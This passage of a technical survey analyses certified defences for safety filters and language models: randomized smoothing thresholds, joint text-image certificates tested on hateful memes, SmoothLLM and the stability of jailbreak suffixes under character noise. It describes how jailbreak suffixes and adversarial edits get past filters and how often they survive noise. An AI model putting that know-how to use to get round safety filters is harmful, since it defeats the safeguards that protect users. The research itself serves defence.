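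Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also avoid testing the level of individual inputs during the attack, because it can take a lot of computation. Afterwards, they use the true probabilities to find where the line from the original to the altered image crosses the boundary, and report the distance to that point. This corresponds to level one half. They argue that a good measure should give the same result for a random classifier as for a majority vote over infinitely many queries. Such a measure makes it easier to compare attacks at different noise levels, but it leaves out the dependence on n that the level-P_a definition captures.

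Däubener and Fischer (2022) point out in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* that an attacker who can see inside the network calculates a change from one set of random samples, but the classifier then uses another. The change may therefore point in slightly the wrong direction for the second set. In their experiments, attacks that used more samples were stronger because the average direction was more accurate.

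The number of samples the classifier used for each answer made little difference to its accuracy under attack. The tests used attacks calculated from 100 samples on several kinds of random network, including two that add Gaussian noise to images of clothing. For the one with more noise, accuracy was 40.6% with one sample per answer and 39.7% with 100. On CIFAR-10, a network that randomly switches off some of its units had 47.2% accuracy with one sample and 47.0% with 100. The largest change was for a network with random weights, whose accuracy rose from 44.7% to 48.0%.

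The networks in this study average their scores instead of taking a majority vote. Däubener and Fischer note that their theory doesn't directly apply to the smoothing method of Cohen and colleagues, though they expect it can be adapted. If it can, it would support the explanation that using few votes protects a classifier mainly by confusing attacks that use its answers to guide their search, since the attacks in this study did not use the answers that way.

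Average accuracy under attack can also stay the same while the levels of individual inputs change greatly. Suppose half of the attacked images have q = 0.55 and the other half have q = 0.45. The classifier is then wrong on 50% of runs whether it uses 1, 101 or 1,001 votes per answer. With one vote, no image reaches level 0.8. With 101 votes, the images with q = 0.55 reach level 0.8, and with 1,001 votes they reach level 0.99. An experiment that reports only accuracy under attack would find no effect of the number of votes.

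## Decision thresholds other than a majority in safety filters and language models

A safety filter decides whether a request to an AI system is harmful. Missing a harmful request may do more harm than blocking a harmless one, so the filter can block a request even if only a small share of its noisy copies are classified as harmful. An attacker must then get nearly all the copies classified as harmless, instead of just over half. Filters that read text also need a different kind of noise, because Gaussian noise can't be added to words.

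### A small threshold for images

Suppose the ideal filter blocks a request when the share of "unsafe" votes is above a threshold τ, and let p_A be the probability of an "unsafe" vote on the original harmful request. With Gaussian noise, the certified radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)), as derived earlier. Φ⁻¹(τ) is 0 at τ = 1/2 and about −3.91 at τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ (0.0046% of votes), so lowering the threshold from the first value to the second adds about 3.91σ to every radius.

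With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, the radius rises from 0.32 to 1.30. An image that gets only 1% "unsafe" votes has a radius of 0.40, although a majority vote would let it through without any attack.

### Why text noise needs a fractional rule

Text noise replaces or masks tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model reads. Suppose it masks each token with probability 0.25, and an attacker replaces one token. A noisy copy could have come from either version of the text only if the noise masks that token, so the two distributions of noisy copies overlap by 0.25.

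As with Gaussian noise, the certificate depends on the worst base classifier with the known p_A. This classifier gives its "unsafe" votes first to copies that the altered text can't produce, which have a total probability of 0.75 under the original text. If p_A is 0.9, the remaining 0.15 must come from copies that both texts can produce. These copies are equally likely under both texts, so at least 15% of the votes on the altered text are still "unsafe".

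Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, give the general bound for this noise. If it masks each token with probability β and the attacker changes d tokens, the remaining share of "unsafe" votes is at least

p_A − (1 − β^d).

For Gaussian noise, the worst classifier outputs "unsafe" wherever the ratio of the two probabilities is below some cut-off. That doesn't work here because all the shared copies have the same ratio, so a cut-off would include either all 0.25 of their probability or none of it, while the worst case includes 0.15. We therefore let the worst classifier give each shared copy a fractional label, here 0.6. Chen and colleagues compare this to the fractional knapsack problem, in which you fill a bag to an exact weight with the items worth least per unit of weight and may cut up the last one. The bound still holds for ordinary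 yes-or-no classifiers, because the fractional classifiers include all of them.

This certificate is much weaker than the one for images. Even if every vote on the original is "unsafe", the guaranteed share of "unsafe" votes after d changed tokens is only β^d. With β = 0.25, that is 25% after one changed token, 6% after two and 1.6% after three, so a majority threshold can't certify even one changed token. Replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary gives a certificate at least as large for the same p_A, but the difference disappears as the vocabulary grows.

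### One certificate for text and images

A harmless caption and a harmless photograph can be hateful together. A filter that classifies the pair therefore needs a guarantee against an attacker who changes both. Separate certificates for the text and the image don't provide this, because each holds only if the other input stays the same.

In their 2026 paper on mixed inputs, Delattre and colleagues derive a joint certificate by treating the noisy text and noisy image as one noisy copy. The probability ratio for the pair is the text ratio multiplied by the image ratio. Gaussian noise makes the image ratio vary continuously, so ties have probability zero. A single cut-off is therefore enough again, and the worst-case classifier gives only yes-or-no labels.

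For masked text, the result has a simple form. If the attacker changes d tokens and moves the image a distance r, the share of "unsafe" votes is at least

β^d Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) − r/σ), where u = (p_A − 1 + β^d)/β^d.

Suppose p_A is 0.99, β is 0.25 and τ is 0.1. The filter can certify one changed token if the image stays the same, or an image change of 3.61σ if the text stays the same. If the attacker can change both the image and one token, the certified image distance falls to 2.00σ. If τ is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ instead, allowing the token change reduces the certified image distance from 6.24σ to 5.31σ.

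When tokens are randomly replaced, the ratio takes more than two values, so a program has to search for the cut-off numerically. The search takes less than a second per input, far less time than running the filter on all the noisy copies.

### Tests on memes

Delattre and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels images and text as safe or unsafe. They selected 400 examples from a collection of hateful memes that LLaVA-Guard labeled safe as text or image alone but unsafe in combination. They replaced tokens with probability 0.25 and used 10,000 samples per example, with τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ and a failure probability of α = 0.01. In the main test, the attacker could only add tokens at the end of the text.

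| Certificate | Average image distance | Average number of added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76, with one added token | 3.07 |

The joint certificate is only slightly weaker than the separate ones. However, the averages cover only about 100 examples for which at least one method certified something, so they overstate what a typical example would get. The paper reports the average of 3.07 tokens in a test with σ = 1.0. If the image distances use the same σ, the small threshold alone adds 3.91 to every image-only radius, nearly the whole average of 3.99.

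The results are weaker if the attacker can change tokens anywhere in the text, with the average falling to 1.02 tokens for the text-only certificate and 0.33 for the joint one. Noise on the whole text also makes the filter less accurate. At σ = 1.0, its accuracy was 33%, compared with 91% with noise only on the added part.

Delattre and colleagues compare their joint method with one that randomly deletes parts of the text and image. They report that when the deletion method kept half of each, none of 100 examples had an "unsafe" share above the threshold. But the average share was 0.12, more than 2,000 times the joint certificate's threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, so they must have used a much higher threshold for this count. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the joint method is better at the same threshold.

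The paper also reports attacks on 20 examples, using 1,000 samples to estimate the votes. The result was 74% "Safe" at the certified limits and 90% with four more tokens. The paper defines these figures as the fraction of trials in which the probability of "Safe" exceeds the decision threshold, but then compares them with 99.995%, the share of "Safe" votes that would violate the certificate. The comparison makes sense only if the figures are average shares of votes. If so, the attacks were on average far from violating the certificate, but a majority vote would already have let a typical attacked example through.

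### What the deployed filter has to do

The certificate guarantees that more than 0.0046% of the votes on an altered input are "unsafe". This only protects anyone if the deployed filter blocks inputs with so small a share of "unsafe" votes. With 10,000 votes, one "unsafe" vote is 0.01% of the total, which is above τ, so the filter has to block an input after even one such vote.

If a vote is "unsafe" with probability p, at least one of n votes is "unsafe" with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = τ, this probability reaches 95% after about 65,000 votes. Certification needs fewer samples because it estimates p_A at the original input, where "unsafe" votes are common.

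The table shows how often such a filter catches an input exactly at the threshold. It also gives the "unsafe" share an input needs for the filter to catch it 95% of the time, and the matching radius for an image with σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9.

| Votes n | Chance of catching an input at τ | Share caught 95% of the time | Radius for that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 2.95% | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 0.30% | 1.01 |
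| 10,000 | 37% | 0.030% | 1.18 |
| 65,000 | 95% | 0.0046% | 1.30 |

This is the level-P_a condition with a different rule for counting votes. The attack succeeds only if all n votes are wrong, so the required wrong-vote probability q* is P_a^(1/n). With 10,000 votes, an input exactly at τ gets past the filter on 63% of runs, so it is an adversarial example of level 0.63 even though τ is the certificate's safety limit.

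Using enough votes is slow. Delattre and colleagues needed about 156 seconds on a graphics processor for 10,000 votes with image noise alone, so 65,000 votes would take about 17 minutes per request. More votes also make false alarms more common. If one in 10,000 noisy copies of a harmless request looks unsafe, the filter blocks that request on 1% of runs with 100 votes, 63% with 10,000 and nearly all with 65,000.

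### The reasons for so small a threshold

The value 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ comes from Chen and colleagues, who drew 100,000 noisy copies of each of a set of harmless prompts. If a filter flags none of the copies of a prompt, the 99% upper bound on its false-alarm probability is

1 − 0.01^(1/100,000) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁵.

They chose this bound as the threshold so that harmless prompts would stay below it. They point out that the bound applies to each prompt separately, and that they had no independent set of prompts to check the false-alarm rate on. Delattre and colleagues adopted the value for a different filter that also processes images.

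Chen and colleagues call the small threshold a workaround, needed because the noisy copies of two different texts overlap so little. When they raised τ to 0.1 or 0.5 in six representative tests, the average certified radius fell to zero. The small threshold also requires a very accurate estimate of p_A, for which they used a million samples per harmful prompt. With a GPT-4o filter and random token replacement, the small threshold gave an average radius of 2.02 tokens. A much larger radius might not be desirable, since they estimate that changing about three tokens is enough to remove the harmful meaning of an average prompt in their test set.

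Delattre and colleagues instead call the threshold conservative because the guarantee fails only if the "unsafe" share drops below 0.0046%. That fairly describes a filter that blocks on the slightest evidence, but a smaller τ also makes the certificate easier to obtain and weakens its guarantee about the votes, a trade-off they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. They also argue that certification requires a filter that is very confident about the original input. This is true for text because the text noise requires p_A to be above 1 − β^d, but for images the same τ gives a positive radius to an input with 1% "unsafe" votes.

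### The SmoothLLM guarantee

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content it would normally refuse. *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence against jailbreaks that add a string of characters, called a suffix, to a harmful request. The defence makes N copies of the whole prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each and runs the model on every copy. A checker labels each response as safe or jailbroken, and the system returns a response that agrees with the majority label, counting ties as safe.

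Let s be the probability that one noisy copy gets a safe response. The defence success probability, the chance that the system returns a safe response, is

Σ C(N, t) s^t (1 − s)^(N−t), with t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

This is the same binomial tail as for the majority vote, except that it counts correct votes instead of wrong ones. The wrong-vote probability q is 1 − s, and a jailbreak reaches level P_a if the defence success probability is at most 1 − P_a. With ten copies, a jailbreak needs q of about 0.67 to reach level 0.8.

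To calculate s, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails if and only if at least k of the suffix's characters change. Then s is the probability that the noise changes at least k of them. In the paper's example, the prompt has 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix, and the noise draws replacements from an alphabet of 100 characters. Changing 5% of the prompt means selecting eight characters. About half the time, at least five of the selected characters are in the suffix and get a new value. The table gives s and the defence success probability for ten copies.

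| k | s, 5% selected | Defence success | s, 10% selected | Defence success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.986 | practically 1 | practically 1 | practically 1 |
| 5 | 0.499 | 0.62 | 0.991 | practically 1 |
| 8 | 0.008 | practically 0 | 0.780 | 0.99 |

The guarantee depends heavily on k, which the defender doesn't know in advance. Extra copies don't help if s is at or below one half. The 2024 revision of the paper misprints the formula for s, which as printed would give practically zero for k = 5 with 5% selected. A later revision corrects it.

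Robey and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold that counts the vote as a jailbreak only if all N copies are jailbroken. For k = 5 and 5% selected, this would raise the chance of a safe vote from 0.62 to 0.999. But this version responds to the original prompt after a safe vote, so the formula no longer gives the probability that the returned response is safe.

### What k-instability requires

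The assumption covers every possible suffix of the same length. For a 95-character suffix and an alphabet of 100 characters, that is 100⁹⁵ strings. Every string that differs from the original suffix in at least k places must fail, and every other string must work. A second working suffix that shares few characters with the first would violate the assumption, even if random noise would almost never produce it. The proof also leaves out changes to the harmful request itself, although the defence adds noise to the whole prompt.

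Robey and colleagues call the assumption "simplifying" and support it with experiments. The original suffixes worked on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama2. After 10% of the suffix's characters were randomly replaced, fewer than 1% still worked. These results show that the suffixes are fragile on average, but don't establish a sharp limit at k. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, points out that the certificate gives no information about attacks that don't depend on a fragile suffix.

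Chen and colleagues use similar character noise to certify a filter, without assuming anything about the attack. With GPT-4o as the filter, the average certified radius was 3.84 characters. The guarantee covers whether the filter recognises a harmful request, not whether the model's response is safe, and it depends on the threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵.

### Attacks that sometimes survive the noise

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, replace the sharp limit with a probability. They call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if

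P[jailbreak | the noise changes at least k suffix characters] ≤ ε.

The probability is over the noise that the defence actually uses. A distant suffix that also works therefore makes almost no difference, and the definition takes account of changes to the request. It gives the bound

s ≥ (1 − ε) · P[the noise selects at least k suffix characters].

The bound assumes that the jailbreak always survives smaller changes. Putting this bound into the binomial tail gives a lower limit on the defence success probability. The formula counts every selected character as changed, but a random replacement can match the old character, so the formula can slightly overstate s. In the earlier example with k = 5 and 5% selected, the difference is about one percentage point.

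The evidence comes from two kinds of jailbreak on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama2 and Vicuna. As the number of changed characters increased, the success rate fell roughly exponentially but levelled off above zero. For character suffixes on Llama2, the fitted success rate after k random replacements was

0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

The last term means that about 1.3% of attempts would still succeed after any number of replacements, which contradicts strict k-instability. Jailbreaks written in ordinary language generally kept working after more changes, and their success rate levelled off at a higher value.

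In the paper's worked example, an organisation accepts ε = 0.05 and wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time. The fitted curve falls below 0.05 at k = 6. With a 240-character prompt, a 100-character suffix and noise on 24 characters, at least six of the noised characters fall in the suffix with probability 0.978. The bound on s is therefore 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.93. The paper recommends ten copies, for which the formula gives a success probability of about 0.99998. Two copies would give 0.995, because ties count as safe.

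The accuracy of these figures depends on the estimate of ε. ε is defined for a single suffix, but the experiments measure an average over many prompts. Suppose 5% of jailbreaks always survive the noise and the rest never do. The average is still 0.05, but the defence fails on 5% of jailbreaks however many copies it uses, instead of on 0.002% of attempts. A defender would need to estimate ε for each prompt, or at least know roughly how much it varies between prompts.

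Kumarappan and Mehrotra also note that they tested only two small models and that the fitted curves may not apply to other models or attacks, so each new setting needs its own measurements. Another limit is their assumption that the attacker doesn't adapt the prompt to the noisy copies within a run.

### How ε, τ and P_a fit together

All three quantities are probabilities or shares between 0 and 1, but they apply at different points in the decision.

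| Quantity | What it describes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Greatest chance that a jailbreak survives when the noise changes at least k suffix characters | Measurements of attacks |
| τ | Vote share that the correct label must keep | The defender's decision rule |
| P_a | Chance of a wrong final answer that the attacker requires | The attacker's goal |

A limit on ε also limits the probability q that a vote is wrong. The decision threshold and the number of votes then determine the probability that the final answer is wrong, which is the one to compare with P_a. In the worked case with ten copies and a majority vote, ε = 0.05 limits q to 0.07 and the probability of a jailbroken answer to about 0.00002. The same bound would not rule out level 0.8 if ε were about 0.67 or higher.
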